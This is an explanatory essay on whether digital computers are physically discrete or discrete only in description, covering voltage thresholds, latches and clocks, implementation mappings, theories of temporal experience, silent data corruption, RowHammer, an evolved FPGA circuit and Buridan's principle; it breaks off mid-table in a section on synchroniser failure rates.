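# Is digital computation physically discrete, or discrete only in its description?

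## The question and the terms it needs

A digital computer works on bits, symbols with two possible values, 0 and 1. Programmers describe it as passing through a series of separate states according to fixed rules. But the machine consists of transistors and wires, and the voltages on those wires change continuously. Are the separate states a physical fact about the computer, or only a convenient way of describing it? Engineers can build good chips without an answer, but philosophers of mind have more need of one, because some theories of consciousness tie experience to what a physical system does over time.

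When a bit changes from 0 to 1, the program's description contains only those two values. The voltage on the wire that carries the bit starts near zero and climbs to the supply voltage, passing through every value on the way. This passage is called a transient. Engineers need a convention to read the voltage as a bit. In an MIT OpenCourseWare course on computer hardware, the lecturer tells students that "the world is not inherently digital" and teaches a convention with two thresholds. A voltage at or below the lower threshold counts as 0, and a voltage at or above the higher one counts as 1. Between them is a "forbidden zone", where a circuit may read the voltage as either 0 or 1, need not be consistent, and may give no reading at all. Engineers leave this gap for reasons of cost and reliability, because a single threshold would assign a bit to every voltage, but only precise and expensive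 circuits could tell which side of it a nearby voltage fell on.

As the lecturer goes on to admit, some physical quantities are discrete. The spin of an electron, for example, takes only certain separate values, but ordinary chips do not store their bits that way. Nor would it help much if time came in steps. If the steps were as short as the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, some 10³⁴ of them would fit into one tick of a 1.7-gigahertz processor, so they could hardly be the steps that the program describes.

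### Discrete, clocked, digital

People who call a computer discrete may mean several things. A quantity is discrete in value if its possible values have gaps between them. It is discrete in time if it changes only at separate moments, such as the ticks of a clock. A system can have one property without the other, and hardware courses distinguish them. University of Washington's *Some terminology*, for example, reserves "digital" for discrete-valued symbols and "synchronous" for systems whose values change at discrete timesteps. Engineers describe a circuit of logic gates with no clock as having only the values 0 and 1, yet its output can change at any moment. A sound recorder that samples a microphone's voltage 44,100 times a second, and has not yet rounded the samples, is discrete in time but not in value. Programmers describe a clocked computer as discrete in both value and time, while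 circuit theorists describe it as continuous in both.

Whether something is digital or analog depends on how it represents things. A digital representation uses tokens of a few types that a reader can reliably tell apart, an idea that owes much to the philosopher John Haugeland. An analog representation uses a magnitude that grows or shrinks with the quantity it stands for. In an analog computer, 34 volts might stand for the number 34, and a larger number would need a larger voltage. A digital computer represents seven as 111 and eight as 1000, using a high voltage for each 1, so eight needs fewer high voltages than seven.

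Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, argues from the history of analog computers that many writers are wrong to equate analog with continuous and digital with discrete. Some analog computers contained a step-function generator, in which a rotating arm touched one contact after another, each wired to a different point on a resistor, so that the output jumped from level to level. The output was discrete, but the machine still represented values by the amount of voltage. A clock whose second hand ticks is analog for the same reason, and so is an hourglass with separate grains of sand. Lewis, in *Analog and Digital*, had already objected that the philosopher Nelson Goodman's account misclassified some analog representations as digital.

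Defenders of the older usage point out that engineers have long spoken that way. But a remark Maley makes in passing matters more to the question about computers than the dispute over the word. He considers it a virtue of his account that one can tell whether a device is analog without first settling whether voltages, liquids or spacetime are really continuous. The same is true of digital devices, so people can agree that a laptop is digital and still disagree about whether anything in it is discrete.

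### From transistor to clock cycle

In the type of transistor that most chips use, the voltage on one terminal controls the current between two others. Below a threshold, around half a volt in the process that MIT OpenCourseWare's *CMOS Technology* (2017) takes as typical, the path between those two terminals does not conduct. Above the threshold, a conducting layer forms and thickens as the voltage rises, so the current increases gradually. Designers think of the transistor as a switch that is either on or off. *CMOS Technology* calls this a "simple mental model", and it holds as long as designers follow certain rules when building circuits.

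A logic gate is a group of transistors whose output depends on its inputs according to a rule such as NOT or AND. The inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, needs only two transistors. One can connect the output wire to the power supply, and the other can connect it to ground. When the input is low, the first conducts and current charges the wire to the supply voltage, which is the climb from 0 to 1 described above. When the input is high, the second drains the wire back to zero. For inputs in the middle of the range, both may conduct for a short time, and a small change at the input makes a large change at the output. This steepness lets a gate take in a slightly degraded 0 or 1 and put out a cleaner one. Designers hold outputs to stricter limits than inputs, and the difference, called the noise margin, is how far a voltage can stray and still count as the same bit.

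A latch holds one bit. Its core is a ring of two inverters, each feeding the other. If the first puts out 1, the second puts out 0, and that 0 keeps the first at 1. The opposite arrangement also sustains itself, so the ring has two stable states. Each is an attractor, meaning that the ring returns to it after a small disturbance. Between them the ring has a balance point, where the slightest disturbance tips it toward one state or the other. A latch that lingers near that point is metastable.

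The clock is a signal that rises and falls at regular intervals. It drives registers, storage elements that take in a new value only when the clock signal rises. Each register contains two latches in a row that are never open together. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sequential Logic* (2017) compares them to the escapement of a mechanical clock, which lets the gear forward one tooth at a time. After each rise, new values spread from the registers through the gates, and the voltages there may be anywhere until they settle. These intermediate voltages don't matter if every register's input has settled before the next rise. So designers make the clock cycle longer than the slowest path through the gates takes, plus the short time for which a register needs a steady input. In the lecture's worked example, the minimum is 10 nanoseconds. Designers get discrete time by waiting for the voltages to settle,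 and according to the University of Washington slide, they can then ignore settling and work with a "simple concept of state".

### Mapping a program onto a machine

A program contains no voltages, so something has to connect it with the hardware that runs it. Philosophers call this relation implementation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* sets out the simplest account of it, which goes back to Hilary Putnam and has two conditions. First, there must be a mapping, a rule that assigns computational states to the system's physical states. Second, if the computation goes from state s₁ to state s₂, then whenever the system is in a physical state that maps onto s₁, it must go on to one that maps onto s₂.

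There is a snag, and it is the mismatch between program and wire over again. Physical descriptions usually give a system uncountably many states, like the points on a line, while a computational description has at most as many as there are whole numbers. The usual remedy is to sort the physical states into classes, or to leave some of them out. Reading a bit from a wire involves both. Write V(t) for the voltage at time t, V_L and V_H for the lower and higher thresholds, and T for the length of a clock cycle. Then the mapping f is

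- f(V) = 0 if V ≤ V_L
- f(V) = 1 if V ≥ V_H
- no value if V lies between them

and the bit at step n is bₙ = f(V(nT)), with the ticks timed so that the voltage has settled by then. V has a value at every instant. The bit has one only for whole numbers n, and the transient never enters the sequence at all. One can then put the question about discreteness as a question about f: does it follow a division that the machine already has, or does it draw one?

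The choice of f matters because, without restrictions on it, a rock warming in the sun implements an alternation between 0 and 1 if f maps its successive temperatures to 0, 1, 0 and 1. Such cases are the basis for triviality arguments, according to which almost any object implements almost any computation.

### Hearing one note after another

The other half of the vocabulary comes from the philosophy of time-consciousness. Suppose a listener hears the note C and, straight after it, the note D. Most people would say that the listener hears C give way to D, which seems to be more than hearing C and then, separately, hearing D. Philosophers say that a succession of experiences is not yet an experience of succession. Barry Dainton, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), sorts the main theories into three models.

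On the cinematic model, the listener has a static experience of C and then a static experience of D, like frames of a film, and neither experience contains the change. Those who hold this view must explain why people are so sure that they hear the change.

On the retentional model, the listener at some moment hears D as present and, in the same momentary experience, is aware of C as just past. The experience represents succession but need not itself take time, just as the word "red" need not be red.

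On the extensional model, which Dainton defends elsewhere, the experience unfolds over time along with the notes. It starts with hearing C and ends with hearing D, and these shorter experiences are its parts. Graziani (2024), in *Extensionalism, Temporal Ontology, and a Novel Compatibility Problem*, divides the view into three claims: what we experience as a whole seems to extend over time, it does extend over time, and its extension explains why it seems extended. The specious present, the stretch of time we experience as a whole, is commonly estimated at about a second.

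Atomism falls between the last two models and is easy to confuse with extensionalism, because both allow that experiences take time. Neural processes take time, so an experience that consists of them cannot be strictly instantaneous. Geoff Lee, whose *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* is the main source for atomism, accepts this but denies that the brief experience of C-then-D has still briefer experiences, a hearing of C and a hearing of D, as parts. His chief reason is that a brain can use information about C only if some trace of it remains when D arrives. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, Dainton says the two views disagree about whether relations among briefer experiences help to explain why the whole seems as it does, which extensionalists accept and atomists deny. It may also be that no one model fits every case,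 as Viera (2019) argues against both camps in *The fragmentary model of temporal experience and the mirroring constraint*.

### What an extensionalist needs from the hardware

Lee also endorses the Temporal Identity Principle, which extends the issue to physical systems. As Builes and Impagnatiello state it in *Experience and Time*, the principle is that an experience occupies the same interval of time as its physical correlate. Anyone who thinks that experiences are physical processes has to accept it. So if hearing C give way to D takes half a second, the physical process must take half a second too.

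Builes and Impagnatiello present the case for extended experiences in order to attack one version of it, on which every basic experience lasts at least some minimum time L. Suppose that being conscious at a time t never depends wholly on what happens after t. Then anyone conscious at t is having, or just finishing, a basic experience that has already lasted at least L, and so was conscious at t − L. The same reasoning applies at t − L, t − 2L and so on, which implies that the person has always been conscious. An extensionalist can reply that experiences divide endlessly and have no minimum length, or that whether someone is conscious now can depend on what happens next. Both replies have drawbacks, but extensionalism survives the argument in some form.

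If a computer took the place of the brain, a cinematic theorist would have little to worry about, since *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) describes the snapshots on that model as supported by "a series of discrete physical events". For a retentionalist, one state with the right content might be enough. The extensionalist has a harder problem. If a computer really were a series of static states, nothing would happen during any of them, and the step from each to the next would take no time. It might seem, then, that nothing in the computer is extended in the way an experience of change would have to be. A billion such states do fill a second or so, but a row of separate states seems to be the mere succession that extensionalists were trying to get beyond. Adding more states would not obviously help. Dainton cites Bergson's point that even infinitely many momentary experiences, packed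 as densely as the points on a line, remain distinct from one another.

If the steps belong only to the description, the extensionalist's prospects look better. The voltages rise and fall, and a transient has earlier and later parts, so the hardware may offer the kind of process she wants. Whether she is entitled to locate the experience in the hardware is a further question.

Answers differ on how much of the discreteness belongs to the machine. One answer is that the discrete states are a useful fiction. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that everything really moves continuously, and Borriello (1996), in *Digital vs. analog*, tells engineering students that it is "convenient" to think of digital systems as having only discrete values. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) extends this idea to computation as a whole, claiming that computation describes physical reality but does not constitute it.

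Another answer is that the discreteness is real but belongs to a higher level than the voltages. An egg can pass through any position above a carton, but it comes to rest in one of twelve hollows, whether or not anyone describes the carton. On this view, the two stable states of a latch are like the hollows.

The question may also have no answer until someone names a level of description. On this view, a bit has exactly two values at the level of logic, the circuit has a continuum of states, and neither level better describes what the machine is really like. Someone who holds this view can accept everything the higher-level realist believes about latches and still deny that it makes the machine discrete independently of any level of description.

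The question may also have different answers for values and for time. A latch settles at one of two voltages whether or not anyone is reading it, but nothing in the latch divides time into cycles. A chip needs a clock to do that, and the clock signal is itself a voltage that rises and falls.

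## What voltages do in a working chip

Voltages can serve as bits because of the shape of an inverter's transfer curve, which plots the output voltage, once it has stopped changing, for every input voltage from zero to the supply voltage. An ideal inverter would output the full supply voltage for every input below a certain point and zero for every input above it. A real inverter's curve starts high and nearly flat, falls steeply but without a jump, and ends low and nearly flat.

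UBC's *EECE481 Lecture 7* treats this shape as a requirement for any valid logic gate. The gate's gain is the size of a small change in the output divided by the size of the input change that caused it. The gain must be above 1 in the middle of the curve, where disturbances grow as they pass through the gate, and below 1 at both ends, where they shrink.

Engineers usually draw the borders where the gain is 1. Each border has an input and an output voltage, so there are four voltages to define. The values below, for an inverter on a 1-volt supply, come from *Please comment on the definition of VOH and VOL for the inverter*, a textbook author's reply to a reader.

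| Voltage | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V_IL | highest input that still counts as 0 | 350 mV |
| V_IH | lowest input that already counts as 1 | 514 mV |
| V_OH | lowest output when the input is a valid 0 | 944 mV |
| V_OL | highest output when the input is a valid 1 | 65 mV |

V_IL and V_IH play the part of V_L and V_H in the mapping f. Leblebici, in *MOS Inverters*, defines them by how an engineer can interpret the input, while MIT's *Digital Circuits (I)* (2000) defines all four voltages by the slope of the curve. The noise margins follow by subtraction:

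- for a 0: NM_L = V_IL − V_OL = 350 − 65 = 285 mV
- for a 1: NM_H = V_OH − V_IH = 944 − 514 = 430 mV

Suppose one inverter outputs 65 mV, the highest voltage allowed for a 0, and interference from a nearby wire adds 200 mV before the signal reaches the next inverter. The second inverter receives 265 mV, which is below 350 mV, so its output is at least 944 mV. Its input was 265 mV from a perfect 0, but its output is at most 56 mV from a perfect 1. If the interference had been 300 mV, the second inverter would have received 365 mV, just inside the steep region, where the average gain is more than 5 and a few more millivolts could spoil the output.

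Exactly where a 0 ends is partly a matter of convention, but whether the curve has a steep stretch between two flat ones depends on the transistors. According to the same reply, many textbooks take V_OH as 1 V and V_OL as 0 V, which raises the margins to 350 and 486 mV. The reply also shows that setting the borders at a slope of −0.5 or −1.5 instead of −1 moves V_IL between 300 and 370 mV, and V_IH between 500 and 555 mV.

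### Two levels that hold themselves

We can use the same numbers to see why a latch keeps its bit. In a ring built from two of these inverters, one wire is at 0 V and the other is at 1 V. If a disturbance lifts the low wire to 300 mV, it is still below V_IL, so the other wire stays above 944 mV, and the inverter that wire feeds pulls the low wire back below 65 mV. The ring's balance point, where both wires have the same voltage, must lie between 350 and 514 mV, because an inverter's output is higher than its input at 350 mV and lower at 514 mV. A disturbance has to push the ring past that point to change the bit.

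The two levels exist only if the ring has power and a gain above 1 somewhere on the curve. With a supply of a few tens of millivolts, the curve would be too shallow everywhere, and the ring would have one resting voltage instead of two.

In a register, whether the two levels exist also depends on the clock. *Metastability and Synchronizers* (Ginosar, 2011) explains that while the clock signal is low, the loop in the register's first latch is open, and the voltage inside follows the input. The latch has two levels to settle at only after the clock rises, which disconnects the input and closes the loop. The voltage is normally already close to one of these levels, but if the input is changing as the clock rises, the latch may become metastable.

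### One cycle at 1 gigahertz

A 1-gigahertz clock has a cycle of 1,000 picoseconds (ps). For a chip with 28-nanometre features, Ginosar estimates that a register's input must stay steady for about 20 ps around the rise of the clock, which he says is close to the delay of a single gate. If each gate takes 20 ps and the longest path between registers runs through 30 gates, a signal takes 600 ps to travel that path.

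The clock rises at 0 ps. One of the registers Ginosar draws has four gate delays between its input and output, so the new bit should appear on the output wire by 80 ps. The change then takes another 600 ps to pass through the gates. Every wire has settled by 680 ps, and nothing happens for the next 310 ps. The next register's input must hold steady for 20 ps starting at 990 ps, and the clock rises again at 1,000 ps.

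On the first register's output wire, the bit is well defined for about 920 ps of the 1,000 ps cycle. At the far end of the longest path, it has its final value for only about 320 ps. The next register needs steady input for just 20 ps, or 2 percent of the cycle, but designers can't count on the window being that short in all conditions. In an example with a low supply voltage and a high temperature, Ginosar puts it at 200 ps, a fifth of the same cycle.

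A single wire spends very little time between the thresholds. If its voltage climbed steadily from 0 to 1 V in 20 ps, it would cross the gap between 350 and 514 mV in about 3 ps. But a transient has no sharp beginning or end, so its length depends on a convention. MIT measures rise time from 10 to 90 percent of the full swing, and a gate's delay from the halfway point of the input's change to the halfway point of the output's.

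For most of the first 680 ps, the voltages represent the wrong bits. For example, a simple circuit adding 1 to 7 (0001 to 0111 in binary) works out each column separately and passes carries to the left, one column at a time. Before any carry has moved, the output wires read 0110, which is 6. As the carries move, the output changes to 0100 (4), then 0000 (0), and finally 1000 (8). Except while wires are briefly crossing between 0 and 1, each wrong answer consists of valid bits. The program's description leaves these answers out because no register stores them.

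The shape of the transfer curve is not enough by itself. If an engineer removed the clock, the wires would still carry bits, but the engineer would need another way to tell which bits to use.

### Several clocks, or none

The formula bₙ = f(V(nT)) assumes that every cycle has the same length T and that n counts the same ticks everywhere in the machine. On a large modern chip, neither assumption holds.

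Even when registers share a clock, the rising signal travels along wires and reaches some of them slightly before others. Designers keep the differences small and make the cycle long enough to allow for them. Processors also change their clock frequency while they run, speeding up for heavy work and slowing down to save power or stay cool, and they stop the clock in idle parts of the chip. With tₙ, the time of the nth rise, in place of nT, the formula covers cycles of any length.

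A large chip contains several clock domains, regions that each follow their own clock. A signal that crosses from one domain to another may arrive at any point in the receiving domain's cycle, so designers pass it through a synchroniser. The simplest synchroniser is two registers in a row. The first may sample the voltage in the middle of a change, and the second samples the first's output a cycle later, which gives the voltage time to settle. The output is almost always a clean bit, but it may appear one or two cycles after the input changed. Ginosar describes this as exchanging an "analog" uncertainty about the voltage for a "digital" one about the cycle.

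Because of that uncertainty, engineers synchronise a single request signal instead of each bit of a number. If they synchronised the bits separately, some might get through in one cycle and others in two, and the receiving domain could read a number that was never sent. The sending domain holds the number steady, raises the request, and waits for an acknowledgement before it changes anything. Each domain has its own count of steps, and no fixed rule converts one count into the other.

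Some circuits have no clock. In the 1990s, engineers at the University of Manchester built the AMULET processors, which ran the same instructions as ordinary ARM chips but coordinated their parts through requests and acknowledgements, so that each part started when its neighbours had finished. Such a machine still carries out steps and runs programs correctly. But where two parts work independently, the design does not fix which finishes first, and the program does not depend on the order. To describe the whole computer as moving from one state to the next, one has to choose how to line up the parts' steps in time.

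### Counting electrons

It would be tempting to conclude that the smooth voltages are what really exists and that the bits are a simplification of them. But a smooth voltage is a simplification too. Take a small transistor gate with a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarad, charged to 0.7 V. The charge is

Q = CV = (0.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ F) × (0.7 V) = 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ coulombs.

An electron carries 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, so the difference between a 0 and a 1 on this gate is about 440 electrons. Adding or removing one electron changes the voltage by 1.6 mV.

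The electrons also move randomly because of heat. Ginosar puts thermal noise in his circuits between a microvolt and a millivolt, but it is larger on a gate this small. The standard formula for the typical noise voltage on a capacitor is √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is now the absolute temperature. At room temperature it gives about 6 mV, which corresponds to the charge of about four electrons. The textbook curve of V(t) is therefore an average, and a sufficiently sensitive instrument would show the voltage jittering around it. The jitter is harmless because it would have to reach more than thirty times its typical size to exceed the 200 mV noise margin.

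The two values of a bit come from the shape of the transfer curve, not from the graininess of charge. Engineers could just as well produce that shape with a million electrons. The electron count on a gate can vary between 0 and 440 with no gap that matches the one between the bit values, so a gate can hold 200 electrons' worth of charge as well as 400. The charge doesn't even have to be a whole number of electrons, because the electrons in the wire leading to the gate can all shift slightly together.

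### Wrong answers from working chips

Noise margins and clock cycles usually prevent physics below the level of bits from affecting a result. Programmers rely on this so heavily that they assume a faulty processor will crash, an assumption that Govindaraju (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, calls a fiction. Engineers at Google had found processor cores (the separate processing units on a chip) that occasionally gave wrong answers with no sign of a fault. Such errors are called silent data corruption.

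*Unreliability At Scale* (2021) quotes at length from the Google report and from one that Facebook, now Meta, published the same year. Google's engineers counted a few such cores per several thousand machines. Facebook's engineers traced some missing files to a single core, number 59, on one machine. When computing 1.1 to the power 53 as a whole number, this core returned 0 instead of 156, though it correctly returned 142 for 1.1 to the power 52. Because of the 0, the software treated a file as empty and skipped it. To find the cause, the engineers had to cut a test program of 430,000 lines down to 60.

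Later studies gave better estimates of how many processors are faulty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, tested more than a million processors at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months and found that 361 per million were faulty. At Google, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimated about 1,000 per million, with a range from 318 to 1,857 across eleven types of machine. They consider these figures a lower bound because their tests miss some faulty chips. Meta (2025) also reports about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays. The median faulty processor in Google's tests produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 50 days.

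For the question of discreteness, the conditions under which the errors appear matter more than their rates. Wang and colleagues examined 27 faulty processors closely, and in six of them the frequency of errors rose exponentially with temperature. One test on one processor failed only above 59 °C, which is well within the normal range, and days of testing below that temperature produced no errors. Another processor had a bad core that made mistakes only when the other cores were busy. The cores did not share the faulty component, but they did share a cooling device, so the busy cores heated the bad one. On a third processor, a test failed only if a particular other test had run just before and left the chip warm.

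Temperature does not appear in any program, but heat left over from earlier work could make two runs end differently even if they began with the same bits and followed the same instructions. So for these processors, the description in bits leaves out something that helps determine the next bits.

Inconsistent answers alone would not establish that. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, use such inconsistency to find defective chips. Their tool makes an ordinary program carry out many of its instructions twice and compares the results. They tested over 3,000 Google servers that were already suspected or known to be defective. The tests caught 100 defective servers, and the duplicate-instruction checks detected 39 percent more than the programs' own checks of their final output. The same instruction with the same inputs sometimes gave two different answers, even within a single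 program.

But Vavelidou and colleagues also produced this effect in a simulation that contained only bits, with no voltages. They fixed one internal signal of a simulated processor permanently at 1, so that the processor always treated a certain operand as ready. Then they had it multiply the same two numbers twice. The first multiplication used a leftover zero because the actual operand had not arrived yet, and the second was correct. The results differed because of internal bits that the program's instructions don't refer to, so a more detailed description in bits would have accounted for the difference. Such a description would not account for the processor that failed only above 59 °C unless it also included the temperature.

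The problem now also affects the training of AI models. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors from ByteDance's training clusters. They replayed a stretch of training on each processor, using the same data and the same random choices every time. The share of replays that went wrong ranged from one in a hundred million on the best processors to all of them on the worst. According to the manufacturer's analysis, the likely cause is that long use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Resistance can drift by any amount, and a processor may run for months before the drift changes a single bit.

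These studies all concern chips that were defective or became so, and they don't make healthy processors any less regular. Even in the defective chips, the errors are nearly always clean but wrong bits, because of the steep part of the transfer curve. Once a disturbance has pushed a voltage well past the middle, the next gates restore it to a perfect 1, just as they would have restored it to a perfect 0. One of Google's cores made an encryption mistake that was perfectly repeatable. It could correctly decrypt messages it had encrypted itself, but any other core decrypting them produced gibberish, so the faulty core was carrying out a definite digital procedure that differed from the specified one.

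### Memory that activity next door can change

Even without a defect, a stored bit can drift from its standard voltage. Most main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, and unlike a latch, the capacitor has no feedback to hold it at one of two levels. The chip therefore has to read every row of cells and write it back at least several times a second. The circuit that reads the cells is itself a kind of latch, which amplifies whatever charge is left into a full 0 or 1. The cell then starts leaking again.

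Opening a row to read it disturbs the rows beside it. The physical causes listed in *PuDHammer* (2025) include small voltage deviations and electrons that stray and get trapped elsewhere. One reading does no noticeable harm, but if a program opens the same row often enough before the next refresh, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that the chip reads its bit as the opposite one. This is called RowHammer. *RowHammer* (2016) reports that the 2014 study that first documented the problem found it in 110 of 129 memory modules from three manufacturers. A short ordinary program was enough to cause the errors on real computers.

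The problem has become worse as cells have shrunk and moved closer together. *RowHammer Vulnerability Counter (RVC)* (2026) puts the number of openings needed at about 140,000 a decade ago and, by a rough estimate, about 500 in the newest chips. At that level, even harmless programs can pass the limit by accident. The limit is also not fixed for a given chip. *DiscoRD* (2026) reports millions of measurements of it on 212 chips and concludes that a single measurement of the lowest value is not a safe setting for all rows.

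According to the computer's instruction manual, reading from one address leaves the contents of every other address unchanged. RowHammer, in which repeatedly opening one row of memory disturbs the charge in nearby rows, breaks that rule on chips that passed their tests, and attackers have used it to change data they had no permission to touch. So the physical memory has causal connections that the description in bits omits. Still, the disturbance builds up in the charge without changing the bit until the number of openings crosses a limit.

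### A circuit that ignored the rules

In all these cases, designers tried to keep physical effects from changing the results and occasionally failed. Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, deliberately allowed such effects to shape the results. He used an FPGA, a chip of small logic cells that can be rewired by loading a new string of bits. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), he set out to find a wiring of 100 cells, in a 10-by-10 corner of the chip, that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The output was to settle at 5 V for one tone and 0 V for the other.

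Thompson allowed no components outside the chip and no clock, since a clock to time the tones would have made the task trivial. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds, so the cells had to distinguish periods tens of thousands of times longer than their own delays.

Thompson used a computer to search for the wiring instead of designing it himself. The computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits and loaded each onto the real chip in turn. It played five half-second bursts of each tone and measured how much the circuit's average output voltage differed between the tones. Then it bred a new set of 50 from the better strings, with random changes, and repeated the process. Thompson's earlier attempts, which scored circuits only on whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, had failed. The scoring had to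 reward small differences in voltage that a reading in bits would have hidden.

The best circuit at generation 220 did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The experiment took two to three weeks.

Thompson then fixed cells at a constant value, checked whether the circuit still worked, and found that it needed only 32 of them. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case much worse. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

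The circuit's performance also depended on temperature and on its location on the chip. It had evolved at temperatures within about 5 degrees of 31 °C and worked perfectly in that range. When Thompson warmed it to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. When he loaded the same string onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, though another member of the final population did almost perfectly there. A further 100 generations restored full performance.

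A wiring diagram with a 0 or 1 on every wire would not explain how this circuit works, because it would omit the interactions between unconnected cells and give no reason why temperature or position matters. Thompson writes that the circuit is "not a digital system" but one that is continuous in both time and value. His evidence about its internal behavior is indirect, because he watched the output pin and never recorded the voltages inside the finished circuit. The finished circuit's output switches cleanly between 0 and 5 V.

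Thompson's circuit was also a single circuit on a single chip, and the search that produced it followed none of the rules designers use to make gates behave as logic. It therefore doesn't show that an ordinary processor works the same way. It does rule out the idea that logic gates deal in bits regardless of where they are or how they are connected. The manufacturer built those cells for digital logic, and a designer who followed the usual rules could have made the same 100 cells behave as two-valued logic.

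## Mathematical results on getting discrete outcomes from continuous motion

Noise margins protect a bit only after the latch storing it has settled. If the input changes just as the clock rises, the latch may start close to the balance point between its two stable voltages, and no design can guarantee that it will leave that point by a fixed time. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2012) derives this limit from a general argument about continuous motion.

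### Buridan's Principle

Buridan's principle, formulated by Leslie Lamport, is that if an input can vary continuously, no device can always turn it into one of several separate outcomes within a fixed time. The name comes from an old puzzle about an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either one.

In the proof for the ass, one bale is at position 0 and the other is at position 1. The ass starts at x, and Aₜ(x) is its position t seconds later. Once it reaches a bale, it stays there.

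1. An ass that starts at a bale is still there at time t, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1.
2. Physical motion is continuous, so a small enough change in the start makes only a small change in the position at time t. That makes Aₜ(x) a continuous function of x.
3. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 takes every value in between, so from some start the ass is exactly halfway between the bales at time t.
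4. By continuity again, all starts close enough to that one leave the ass somewhere between the bales at time t.

So for any deadline, there is a range of starting positions from which the ass reaches neither bale in time. A later deadline can narrow this range but can't remove it. According to Lamport, asses don't starve this way in practice because the range for a deadline of several days is too narrow to hit, even on purpose.

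The proof assumes nothing about how the ass chooses, so a cleverer rule doesn't help. For example, if the rule is to go left when undecided, the ass must first determine whether it is undecided, which is another yes-or-no outcome that depends on a continuous input.

Giving up either the deadline or the separate outcomes helps. A driver who sees a tree in the middle of the road can stop in front of it and take as long as necessary to pick a side. Someone torn between chocolate and vanilla can have half of each. A driver at a railway crossing with a train coming has neither option. Drivers who arrive early enough are past the track when the train comes, and those who arrive late enough have not yet reached it, so for some arrival times in between, the car is on the track.

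Lamport wrote nearly all of *Buridan's Principle* in 1984. One reviewer for the journal *Science* called it a work "of major philosophical importance", and another thought it might be "an elaborate joke". The journal rejected it.

The proof needs continuity only over finite stretches of time. An engineer might object to step 2 because a latch ends up at one of two voltages wherever it starts, so the final voltage jumps as the starting voltage passes the balance point. Lamport and Palais (2017) accept this jump in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, which dates from 1976. But if two latches start on opposite sides of the balance point, their voltages stay close for a while before separating, and the closer they start, the longer this takes. The jump appears only in the limit of infinite time.

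Their own proof is more general and treats entire input and output signals as points in a space. One example is a device with two input wires that is meant to put out a positive pulse if wire a receives a signal first and a negative pulse if wire b does. If the pulse has to come by a deadline, one cannot change a positive pulse continuously into a negative one without passing through outputs that are neither. Without the deadline, one can, by delaying the positive pulse more and more until no pulse ever comes and then bringing a negative one in from the far future. The possible inputs form one connected range, and a continuous device turns a connected range of inputs into a connected range of outputs. Some inputs must therefore produce no proper pulse by the deadline.

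Lamport and Palais could derive the continuity from fairly natural assumptions for devices that obey ordinary differential equations, but they knew of no general result for partial differential equations.

### A latch near its balance point

For a latch, one can calculate how long the delay lasts. Ginosar models the two inverters in the ring as amplifiers. Each has gain g and drives the other's input, which has capacitance C, through a resistance R. Let V_P and V_Q be the voltages of the two wires, measured from the balance point. Then

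C · dV_P/dt = (−g·V_Q − V_P) / R

C · dV_Q/dt = (−g·V_P − V_Q) / R

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the difference V = V_P − V_Q:

dV/dt = V/τ, where τ = RC/(g − 1)

The difference grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so if it starts at V₀, then

V(t) = V₀ · e^(t/τ)

The sign of V₀ determines which bit the latch stores. If the gain were below 1, τ would be negative and the difference would shrink to zero, so the latch would have one resting voltage instead of two.

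The exponential growth lasts until the difference reaches about 0.1 volts, which is near the transistors' threshold. Call that voltage V₁. The time the latch takes to get there is

t = τ · ln(V₁/V₀)

With τ at 10 picoseconds (ps), a latch that starts 1 microvolt from balance escapes in about 115 ps. A latch that starts a thousand times closer, at 1 nanovolt, takes only 69 ps longer. At V₀ = 0 the formula gives an infinite time, so in this model a latch that starts exactly at balance never reaches either bit.

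Because of the logarithm, long delays require extremely precise starting conditions. When Ginosar simulated a latch entering metastability, he shifted the timing of the input change relative to the clock in steps of 100 ps, then 1 ps, and finally 0.0001 ps.

In practice nobody knows V₀ in advance, but its probability distribution is enough to calculate the chance that the latch is still metastable after time t. Suppose V₀ is equally likely to take any value between −V₁ and V₁. The latch is still metastable after time t only if V₀ was within V₁·e^(−t/τ) of zero, which has probability e^(−t/τ).

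### How often a synchroniser fails

A latch is at risk when its input changes within a short window around the rise of the clock. Let T_W be the width of the window, F_C the clock frequency, and F_D the number of times per second that the input changes. If the changes have no fixed relation to the clock, a fraction T_W·F_C of them fall inside the window, so the latch enters metastability T_W·F_C·F_D times a second. Suppose another circuit reads the latch after a settling time S. A fraction e^(−S/τ) of the episodes last longer than that, so the mean time between failures is

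MTBF = e^(S/τ) / (T_W · F_C · F_D)

Ginosar works through one example under ordinary conditions and one with a low supply voltage and a high temperature. In both, the latch has one clock cycle to settle.

| | Ordinary conditions | Low voltage, high temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency F_C | 1 GHz | 1 GHz |
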